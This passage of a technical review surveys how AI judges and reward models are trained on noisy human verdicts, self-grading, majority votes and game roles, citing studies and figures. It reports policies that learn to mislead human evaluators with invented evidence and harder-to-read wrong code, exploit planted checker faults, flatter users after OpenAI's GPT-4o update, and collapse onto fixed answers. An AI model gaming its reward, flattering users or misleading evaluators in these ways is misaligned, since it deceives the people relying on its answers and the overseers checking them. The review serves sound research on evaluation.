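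The documented schedules are much slower than DeepMind's simulated one. Anthropic retrained about once a week in 2022, and Meta released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one every five weeks. A simulated labeller answers immediately, but with human labellers the policy has to pause for every batch. Even with 64 lawyers working in parallel and taking fifteen minutes per label, 20,000 labels in batches of 64 would take about 78 hours of labelling.

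The workforce is also less steady than a training loop would need. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language feature, reports that about 30,000 professionals work on Mercor's platform each week, according to the company. One of them, under the pseudonym Katya, joined a project with several hundred others. The project paused without warning two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later.

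Katya's project also shows that some of the money now goes to writing grading criteria instead of judging a policy's current answers. The workers wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of criteria for a good answer. Each task took several hours. A model can apply such a list to any number of later answers at little cost, but the list contains only what its writer thought of beforehand. If the policy learns to meet every criterion with a poor answer, the score stays high until somebody reads the answer and revises the list.

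## Judges trained on human verdicts that are sometimes wrong

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael of New York University fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a debate judge on human verdicts, including the wrong ones. The training data was 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from two earlier experiments, in which people read the arguments, picked a side and stated their confidence. The questions were about short stories, and these people could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Roughly 10% of the verdicts, or about 160, may be wrong.

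Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they argued for the correct answer only half the time. Fine-tuning made it more accurate on held-back transcripts and close to ideally calibrated, meaning that verdicts it gives with 70% confidence, for example, are right about 70% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues then froze the judge and trained debaters and consultants to convince it. On 433 new questions, it was right 77% of the time when it read debates and 68% when it read a single consultant. Its accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters improved, but did not rise as the consultants improved.

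Labels that were sometimes wrong were therefore good enough to train a useful judge. The study can't show how much the errors hurt the judge's performance, because Arnesen and colleagues did not train a second judge on the same transcripts with the correct answers. The gap between the judge's 77% and the labellers' 90% doesn't measure this either, because the judge was reading arguments from a much smaller model than the GPT-4 debaters in its training transcripts, about questions chosen for their difficulty.

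The trained consultants seem to have found weaknesses specific to this judge. The debaters that won most often with this judge also won most often with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. Those weaknesses might come from the human labels or from the fine-tuning itself, which the study does not separate.

### Errors that average out and errors that the judge learns

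The damage from 160 wrong labels depends on which answers are mislabelled. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the question or answer, such as a keyword. Random errors did little harm in the thousand-answer example, where they pulled the judge's scores towards the middle but left its verdicts unchanged. The policy still earns more for right answers than for wrong ones, but by a smaller margin. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, gives that margin as 1 − a − r, where a is the rate of accepting wrong answers and r the rate of rejecting right ones. With both rates at 10%, the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.8.

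In most experiments that put random errors directly into a policy's reward, learning slows down. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards on 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Now suppose a labeller accepts the same 10% of wrong answers, but always because they contain an invented statistic. The judge then gives high scores to answers with invented statistics, as it did with the persuasive cue in the earlier example, and the policy can put one in every answer. The false-positive rate climbs from 10% towards 100%, even though the labeller's habit hasn't changed.

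Egashira and colleagues saw policies exploit errors like this when they trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that was perfect except for one planted fault. In some runs, the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and then do mostly sound arithmetic. Accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker, because nearly every answer earned full reward, which left the policy little to learn from. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code and make up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

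The initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. A word that is rare at first can still take over if the policy writes it often enough for training to reinforce it. Rejecting right answers did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. When the checker rejected right answers in a particular format, the policy stopped using that format and ended almost as accurate as it would have been with a correct checker. This suggests that, for a judge trained on human verdicts, a labeller who is too lenient is more dangerous than one who is too strict. The evidence is limited, because the experiments used planted faults, a fixed checker and a single arithmetic task.

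### Evaluators with a few minutes to decide

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy trained on an imitation of human judgment also gets better at fooling actual people. They used multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and programming problems, both with known answers. For the reading questions, they trained the policy against one of two reward models, one that had learned from human verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question and one that had learned from chatbot users' preferences.

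For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check programs. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the training reward accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

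After training, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the policy they were judging. The false-positive rates below cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

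| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy barely improved. On the reading questions, they learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The wrong programs became harder to read, and they passed the tests the students wrote, which the policy had never seen. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their mistakes.

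The reward stayed fixed during training in all three cases, but new labels from the same people would not have helped much. In the first row, those people would have marked 65% of the wrong answers given after training as correct, up from 41% before.

Later work casts doubt on how natural the experiment was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the result to bugs in the training set-up. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that the code cut each story to 482 tokens for the policy, which left most questions unanswerable. The reward models were given none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the training with the chatbot users' reward model, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. It could raise its reward by sounding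 convincing, but it usually lacked the text it needed to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues next gave both models the full story, switched to a policy that could read long texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose as the reward rose. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. The code for the programming task had a milder fault that cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the programming result.

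Wen and colleagues reply that many training frameworks cut long texts, and that they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. But their evaluators had the story, so this judge had less information than the people it stood for. The measurements on people still show that a policy trained against an uninformed judge can become more misleading to humans, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true labels, and those policies misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, so better labels would have prevented much of the problem.

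### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company does not say how much each change contributed or whether it used the ratings to train a judge.

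A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer. Users may well give one to an answer that calls a bad plan brilliant, and because many of them share this weakness, collecting more ratings doesn't average it out. OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Chandna and colleagues criticise Wen and colleagues but accept that optimising for user approval has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems. They think feedback from paid annotators may be different.

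The checks before release missed the problem partly because they had the same weakness. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well. It finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI has since said it will let such qualitative concerns block a release even when user tests look good.

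### How a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes

Even occasional wrong labels can cause models that learn from debate verdicts to make many more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k times d on a problem where the debaters would make only d mistakes under a reliable judge. In this setting, the debaters know what kinds of judge they might face, but not which one they have.

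A small case based on their proof, with d equal to 5, shows how this happens. The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. Exactly one of 20 arguments proves the answer if it is yes, and none does if it is no. In each round the debaters give an answer and try two arguments, and the judge says yes only if one of the two is the argument that proves it. After ten rounds they have tried all 20. If they alternate between yes and no in those rounds, they make five mistakes, and afterwards they know the answer.

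If the judge can overlook the winning argument up to three times, a failed attempt no longer rules an argument out, so the debaters have to try each one four times. This takes 40 rounds and leads to 20 mistakes, or (k + 1) × d.

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees a label for the question itself after every round. If three of those labels are false, a learner that follows the majority of the labels so far makes at most seven mistakes, and that limit would be the same with 2,000 arguments. A debate verdict is less informative because it covers only the arguments the debaters tried, and one wrong verdict can undo a long search.

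The debaters in this proof cooperate to find the truth, so the mistakes don't come from rivalry between them. Smarter strategies can do somewhat better than answering yes and no in turn, but Lechner and colleagues show that the number of mistakes grows with k × d under any strategy. They also give a method that makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average. In another of their examples, a reliable judge gives the right verdict on three of the four possible pairs of arguments. If the verdict is also corrupted in a third of the rounds, always towards the wrong answer, it is right in exactly half of all rounds (2/3 × 3/4), and the debaters learn nothing from it.

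In all of this, the debaters learn and the judge stays fixed. A judge that trains on human verdicts has an easier task, because each label applies directly to the transcript it has just read. A few scattered errors should harm it about as little as they harm an ordinary online learner. But the policy that trains on this judge's verdicts is in the debaters' position, and the theorem's k counts wrong verdicts over all of training. A mistake the judge has learned recurs whenever the policy triggers it, so k keeps growing. If d is 5 and one verdict in ten is wrong, k times d is half the number of rounds, as many mistakes as guessing would produce. The proof assumes that the errors come at the worst moments in problems built to be hard, so it is a reason to take small error rates seriously, not an estimate for any real debate.

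### Better-informed labellers and AI critics

People can often give better labels when they have more time. The true labels for the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, while Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes and misjudged about half of the trained policies' answers. Arnesen and colleagues used a version of this idea for some consultancies, where they showed the judge in training only the first round of speeches but gave it the verdict that a person had reached after the third. They accept that this may have made the judge less well calibrated. More time doesn't help with questions that nobody available could answer, and those are the questions on which developers most want AI assistance.

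Showing labellers an AI critique could help them avoid wrong verdicts, as long as the critique is honest. A critic should catch the most common kind of error, which is accepting a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where the judges were language models, these false positives made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of the 20 combinations. But critics can also make up faults, and a labeller who believes them will reject right answers. Fabricated objections were rare on one benchmark, ARC (0.8–1.7%), and more common on programming problems (3.0–10.7%).

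An October 2026 study by Carro, Mester and colleagues, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how debate affects human judges. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read either a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or the arguments of a single consultant, and then chose again. About half of them held a false belief about the general topic beforehand. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

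The gain from debate is statistically significant but easy to overrate. With two options, people who forgot their first choice and guessed at random would have improved from 41.3% to 50% on average. The consultancy group started above 50%, so guessing again would not have raised its accuracy. If developers had used the verdicts given after the debates as training labels, 42% of the labels would have been wrong. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, is not statistically significant.

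Rhetoric may weaken the effect further. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges when the correct answer is known. It cites earlier findings that even trained judges are prone to hindsight bias and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure they hear).

Language models gained less from the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just misses statistical significance. Both were still right far more often than the human participants, so a developer who cared only about label accuracy would choose either model over these people. The models mostly knew the answers already, and the result gives little reason to expect debate to help them on questions where they did not. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on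 Debate*, Julian Michael, who co-wrote the New York University study, said he thought models were not very good at judging or debating. He expected debate to need as much human feedback as companies already collect for ordinary RLHF.

### Several judges

Taking the majority verdict of several labellers removes random errors quickly. If each of three people is independently right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But when most people make the same systematic error, a majority vote makes it more frequent. The false-positive rates in the first row of the table illustrate this, assuming that every wrong answer is equally convincing and that people decide independently. Before the policy's training, one person accepts 41% of the wrong answers and a majority of three would accept 37%. After training, one person accepts 65% and a majority of three would accept 72%.

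Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language models judging together provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

Carro and colleagues tried several ways of combining judges. Weighted voting, in which some votes count for more than others, raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried with people. No method significantly improved the accuracy of groups of language models, however many judges they added. When copies of the same model discussed their verdicts, a minority that started out right gave in to the majority more often than a minority that started out wrong, even when its members had been more confident. In groups of different models, minorities that started out wrong gave in more often.

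## Judges trained on their own verdicts or on agreement among answers

A developer with no answer key and no human labellers can have a model label its own training data. The model can grade its own answers, or answer each question many times and treat the most common answer as correct.

### Models that grade their own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both policy and judge. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and on 1,630 examples of judging, which they kept only if the scores agreed with human rankings. Each round of self-training then went like this:

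1. A fixed model writes new prompts, and the model in training writes four answers to each.
2. The same model grades every answer out of five, three times over, and averages the grades.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a training pair.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The updated model begins the next round.

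The pairs contain answers but no judgments, so training on them changes the judge only because it shares its parameters with the policy. Even so, two rounds of self-training raised the judge's agreement with human rankings slightly, from 78.7% to 81.7%. Training on human-labeled judging examples had produced a larger gain, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

Most of the evidence that the answers improved comes from using GPT-4 as a judge. It rated them better than GPT-4 Turbo's answers 9.9% of the time before self-training and 20.4% after two rounds. The answers more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues accept may have helped. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and saw the same trend. Mathematics benefited least, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

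*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to train the judging as well. The model judges the same answer eleven times, then acts as a "meta-judge" that compares pairs of those judgments and picks the one it rates as more accurate. The judgments that do best and worst become a training pair for the judge. Over four rounds, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred Llama-3-8B's answers, adjusted for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the meta-judge, it reached 35.5%.

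The evidence that the judge itself improved is weaker. In one test, its agreement with GPT-4 after four rounds was 79.3% with the meta-judge and 78.4% without it. The meta-judge also became biased towards the judgment with the higher score, favouring it 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones. The training used no labels that could show when a score was too high. The researchers trained the judge in only the first two rounds.

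### Zhou's hidden audit

GPT-4 may favor the same features of an answer as the model it grades, so these experiments can't separate better answers from more appealing ones. Zhou used GSM8K to tell them apart because every problem in it has a known integer answer. A Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing the answer key. DPO then trained it to favor the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A program checked the model's final answers to held-out test questions against the answer key.

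The audit compares the judge's acceptance rate with the policy's accuracy. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the false-positive rate, and m the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts correct answers at the rate 1 − m and wrong ones at the rate f, so

acceptance rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting the accuracy a gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a)f − am

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 20.9% of the 1,319 test questions correctly. As a judge, it rejected 3.6% of the correct answers and accepted 65.1% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepted 72% of all answers, and the gap between its acceptance rate and its accuracy was about 0.51 (0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036). After training, the acceptance rate averaged 94% over three runs while accuracy stayed at 20%, so a developer who relied on the judge would have believed that nearly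 every answer was right.

The judge shares parameters with the policy, so it might have become more lenient. To check this, Zhou had the original judge grade the new answers on a subset of 128 questions. Its false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89%, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. They were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with faulty arithmetic.

A control run used the same algorithm and data but replaced the judge's verdicts with an exact match to the answer key. Accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from training on preference pairs.

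Other judges also accepted the new errors, although the policy had never trained against those judges. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
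| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

If the three judges in the last row had erred independently, they would have jointly accepted about 47% of the wrong answers after training. They jointly accepted more than that because they tend to accept the same kinds of mistake. The problem got worse when their unanimous verdict was used as the reward. The policy learned to produce answers that all three accept, and the share of its wrong answers that they jointly accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that reward, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after.

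When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs but did not rise in the other two.

The main result also comes from an artificial setting. Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning by demanding a short, structured answer, which kept accuracy low on problems the model could otherwise solve. When the models could reason at length, accuracy before training was 76–88% and the gap afterwards was only 0.09 to 0.13. This follows from the formula, because f cannot exceed 1 and so the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. A small gap doesn't mean that the judge is good. In one of these runs, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap was small only because few answers were wrong. The danger is greatest on problems near the limit of the policy's ability, where developers most need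 a judge.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject when unsure, did not help much. Its false-positive rate on the trained policy's answers was still 0.719. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the proposed one, and to accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012, even though the judge could see the proposed answer throughout.

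Under this rule, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by arriving at the same wrong answer. It solved about 93% of these problems, so if it works independently, its false-positive rate should be at most about 0.07. The judge that was only told to recompute had a rate of 0.719, about ten times that limit, so the proposed answer must have influenced its own.

The remedy worked so well partly because the judge was far more capable than the policy. The same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but 20% as a policy with its reasoning held back. On programming problems, Zhou measured the gap after each judge had chosen one of 16 candidate programs. Committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

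Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

In GSM8K, the surest way to check an answer without a key is to solve the problem again. Answers to some other tasks are much easier to check. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 may take several attempts, but checking (7 × 3) − 2 takes one line of arithmetic. Likewise, anyone can check a proposed integral by differentiating it.

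Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on both kinds of task, using a copy of the same model as the judge. The judge saw only the final answer, so the policy could not sway it with commentary. On Countdown, they tried four judge prompts. With three of them, the policy learned to get wrong answers approved, and its real performance suffered. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, much as it did when a program checked its answers.

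On a set of simple integrals, the judge accepted roughly 10% of wrong answers and rejected roughly 10% of correct ones, yet the policy kept improving. Simonds and colleagues then had the model write practice problems as well as solve and judge them. The model scored 43% on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition, an 8% improvement on the starting model. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so that comparison means little. With GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger policy went from 50% to 67%, well above GPT-4o's own 42%.

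These results are good evidence that a model can supply a useful reward when checking is easy. They are weaker evidence about training a judge on its own verdicts, because Simonds and colleagues kept the judge frozen, which they suspect is why progress levelled off. The successful Countdown prompt also depended partly on ground truth. The researchers refined it to reduce false positives, and they used a formal checker to measure how reliable each prompt remained during training. A developer without such a checker would have had trouble telling the good prompt from the three that failed.

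### Agreement as a label

When a judge solves a problem before grading an answer, it compares two independent attempts. Majority voting compares many. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the policy answers each question 64 times and the most common final answer becomes the label. The policy is then trained on 32 of those attempts, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. This method has no separate judge to update, because the vote changes whenever the policy does.

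"Test-time" means that the policy trains on the test questions, without their answers. With this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Its score also rose on benchmarks it had not trained on. But on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

R-Zero also has the model write the questions, so no answer key could exist, and uses the majority answer as the label. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes it as the first self-play method of this kind with no outside grounding.

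A small calculation shows when voting helps. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the policy gives the right one with probability p, and three attempts vote. A right attempt is in the majority unless both of the others are wrong, so it earns the reward with probability 1 − (1 − p)². A wrong attempt earns it with probability 1 − p². The difference is p² − (1 − p)², which simplifies to 2p − 1. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows that the average push towards the right answer is

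F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push acts on the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). At p = 0.6, a right attempt earns the reward 84% of the time and a wrong one 64% of the time, so F is +0.048. At p = 0.4 the two rates swap and F is −0.048. With updates of ten times F, large enough to show the effect quickly, the chance of a right answer changes like this:

| Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
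| 60% | 71% | 85% | 93% |
| 40% | 29% | 15% | 7% |

A model trained to imitate labels drawn from its own probabilities stays the same on average, but rewarding its attempts for matching the most common answer makes that answer more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on the most common answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is right. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority, for example with 30% of the attempts if the wrong attempts are scattered over many other answers.

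Average accuracy can rise even while the policy entrenches some of its errors. For example, suppose a policy starts out answering 70 of 100 questions correctly 60% of the time and the other 30 correctly 40% of the time. If training makes it almost always right on the 70 and almost never right on the 30, its average accuracy rises from 54% to about 70%. If the right answer to a question disappears from the policy's attempts, no later vote can choose it.

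In this calculation, accuracy can never exceed the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one at the start. Zuo and colleagues exceeded that limit. On one benchmark, the trained policy's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of the original policy's votes. What a policy learns from one question can improve its answers to others, including some it would have got wrong.

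They also offer an explanation for the gains on AIME: although the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems at the start, 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 10 give the most popular wrong answer, 3 give the right one and 87 give other wrong answers. The 87 correctly get a reward of zero, so 87% of the rewards are right.

But that figure overstates how well the method works, because every rewarded attempt in this example was wrong. *TRUER* (2026) makes the same criticism, based on an audit of a smaller model trained on MATH-500. Near the end of training, 82% of the remaining reward errors were rewards for wrong answers. The high share of correct rewards explains why training on a bad label may do limited damage, but it doesn't explain how the policy would find the right answer to that question.

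Some later work is more favourable to voting. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards track rewards based on known answers, and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that even incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally needs an answer key.)

### Collapse after early gains

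Training on majority votes for too long can reverse the gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports runs in which the self-assigned reward suddenly jumped while accuracy on held-out questions collapsed. The policy had learned to give the same answer every time, which earned the reward more easily than solving the problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 steps of training on science questions, answered "0" to unrelated problems. In one of them, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose but still gave 0 as the final answer. All its attempts agreed, so each earned full reward.

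The damage can be limited to the final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models scored about as well on programming and general-knowledge tests after such a collapse as before it, probably because their reasoning stayed largely intact. A developer can easily notice a model that answers 0 to everything, but a model that has become certain of a different wrong answer on each of 30 questions is much harder to notice.

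The calculation for a single question does not explain why a policy would give the same answer to every question. Ding's explanation starts from a finding in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Ding proposes that this happens because problems share parameters. Some parameters push every answer in the same direction, for example towards a particular number, and receive training signal from all the problems at once, while parameters that affect only one problem receive signal only from that problem. With more problems, the policy takes longer to settle on an answer to each, which gives the shared preference more time to grow.

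In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers and different problems initially favour different ones. Simulations show a collapse once

N × λ² × ln(0.096 / F) ≈ 2.6

Here N is the number of problems, λ is how strongly the common preference moves each answer, F is the size of the initial push, and 0.096 is the largest value F can take. When λ is 0.1, the critical number of problems is about 370 if the policy initially gives its favoured answer 60% of the time, and about 1,900 if it does so 70% of the time. Above roughly 79%, a small common preference dies out and the collapse does not happen. Policies whose answers vary most at the start are therefore the most likely to collapse, and they also have the most to learn.

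Ding tested the idea on a small neural network. Removing the parameters that shift all answers together prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring them brought it back. The theory predicted individual runs less well and underestimated how often they collapsed. Nobody has shown that the same formula holds for large language models, but the theory fits the evidence that voting is safest on small sets of problems, such as the 30 in AIME.

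### Consistency without validity in moral arguments

Voting works only when a program can match the final answers, which rules out essays and advice. For open-ended work, a developer without labels has to return to the model's own verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used them at Google DeepMind to test whether rewarding good moral arguments would improve a model's moral judgment.

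The study used 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. A logic solver confirmed that, as encoded, no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties. A Gemma-4 model with 8 billion parameters, 4.5 billion of them counted as "effective", wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, each from an assigned ethical framework such as utilitarianism. The same model was also the judge, so the judge and the policy shared their parameters. It compared every pair of arguments for quality in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the preference changed with the order.

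They tested the policy on moral questions from outside the training set:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flip when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from either side | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The policy became more consistent, but its judgments did not improve. It wrote "must" and "should" more often, which the judge had rewarded, and replaced hedged advice with firm verdicts. No label used in the training loop penalises accepting a false premise. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for reaching a verdict does so in the easiest way, by accepting the premises in the prompt.

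The same training made the model more consistent when it gave verdicts on dilemmas but less consistent when it judged arguments. When it judged pairs of arguments written by people, the share it left unsettled grew from 33.5% to 47.3%, mostly because its preference depended more often on the order of the arguments. Among pairs it could settle both before and after training, it picked the argument that human raters preferred 82.4% of the time before and 82.2% after.

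De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues never trained the policy against a frozen judge, so they can't tell whether self-judging caused these changes or any reward for argument quality would have done the same. They trained each version of the policy only once, though two variants also became more consistent without judging better. Consistency was also easy to get without training. Four worked examples in the prompt cut the original model's flipped verdicts to 2.1%, but its acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29%.

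## Judges trained on game outcomes, game roles or later verdicts

Developers can't use majority votes to label essays or advice, and a judge that trains on its own verdicts mostly becomes more confident in them. When models play games with each other, developers can base labels on the role each model played, who won, or the verdict a judge reaches after more argument. These labels need no answer key, but they differ in how reliably they match the truth.

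### How J-Zero trains its judge

J-Zero, which Chu and colleagues released in August 2026, takes its labels from roles. A Challenger sets tasks, a Solver answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The Challenger and the Solver start as copies of one language model, while the judge is a separate reward model. Most tasks are open-ended, such as writing a tactful resignation email. Each iteration has three stages:

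1. The Challenger trains for five steps. The Solver writes several answers to each task, and the judge scores them between 0 and 1. The Challenger earns 1 minus the average score, less a penalty for tasks that resemble others in the batch. A task on which the Solver averages 0.3 therefore earns at most 0.7.
2. The Solver trains for fifteen steps, with the judge's score as its reward. It practises on the tasks where its scores varied most, because a task on which every answer scores the same teaches it nothing.
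3. The judge trains for eight steps on pairs of answers to tasks held back from the Solver's training. It continues from its parameters at the end of the previous iteration.

In half of the judge's training pairs, the Solver and the Challenger have answered the same task, and the label always favours the Solver because it has been trained to answer well, while the Challenger has been trained only to set hard tasks. For the other half, the Challenger splits a task into three to five subtasks, the Solver answers each one, and the Challenger combines the results. The label always favours the combined answer over one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt. These pairs are meant to give the judge examples of better answers than the Solver can yet write, so that the judge can recognise when the Solver improves.

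The judge trains on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The scores it gives the answers affect the size of the loss but never the label.

### What updating the judge added

Chu and colleagues tested J-Zero on eleven benchmarks with checkable answers and three open-ended ones. Averaged over two model sizes, J-Zero beat R-Zero, which uses majority votes, by 4.2 points on the checkable benchmarks and 8.0 on the open-ended ones. R-Zero got worse after two iterations, while J-Zero was still improving at the tenth.

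R-Zero has no reward model, so this lead combines the benefit of having one with the benefit of updating it. A run with a frozen judge separates the two. These are the average scores for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero with a co-trained judge | 54.38 | 20.81 |

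For three iterations, the run with a frozen judge kept pace with the run that updated its judge, then it levelled off. Updating the judge added 1.66 points on checkable benchmarks and 4.44 on open-ended ones. The frozen-judge run achieved about four-fifths of the total gain on checkable benchmarks and three-fifths on open-ended ones.

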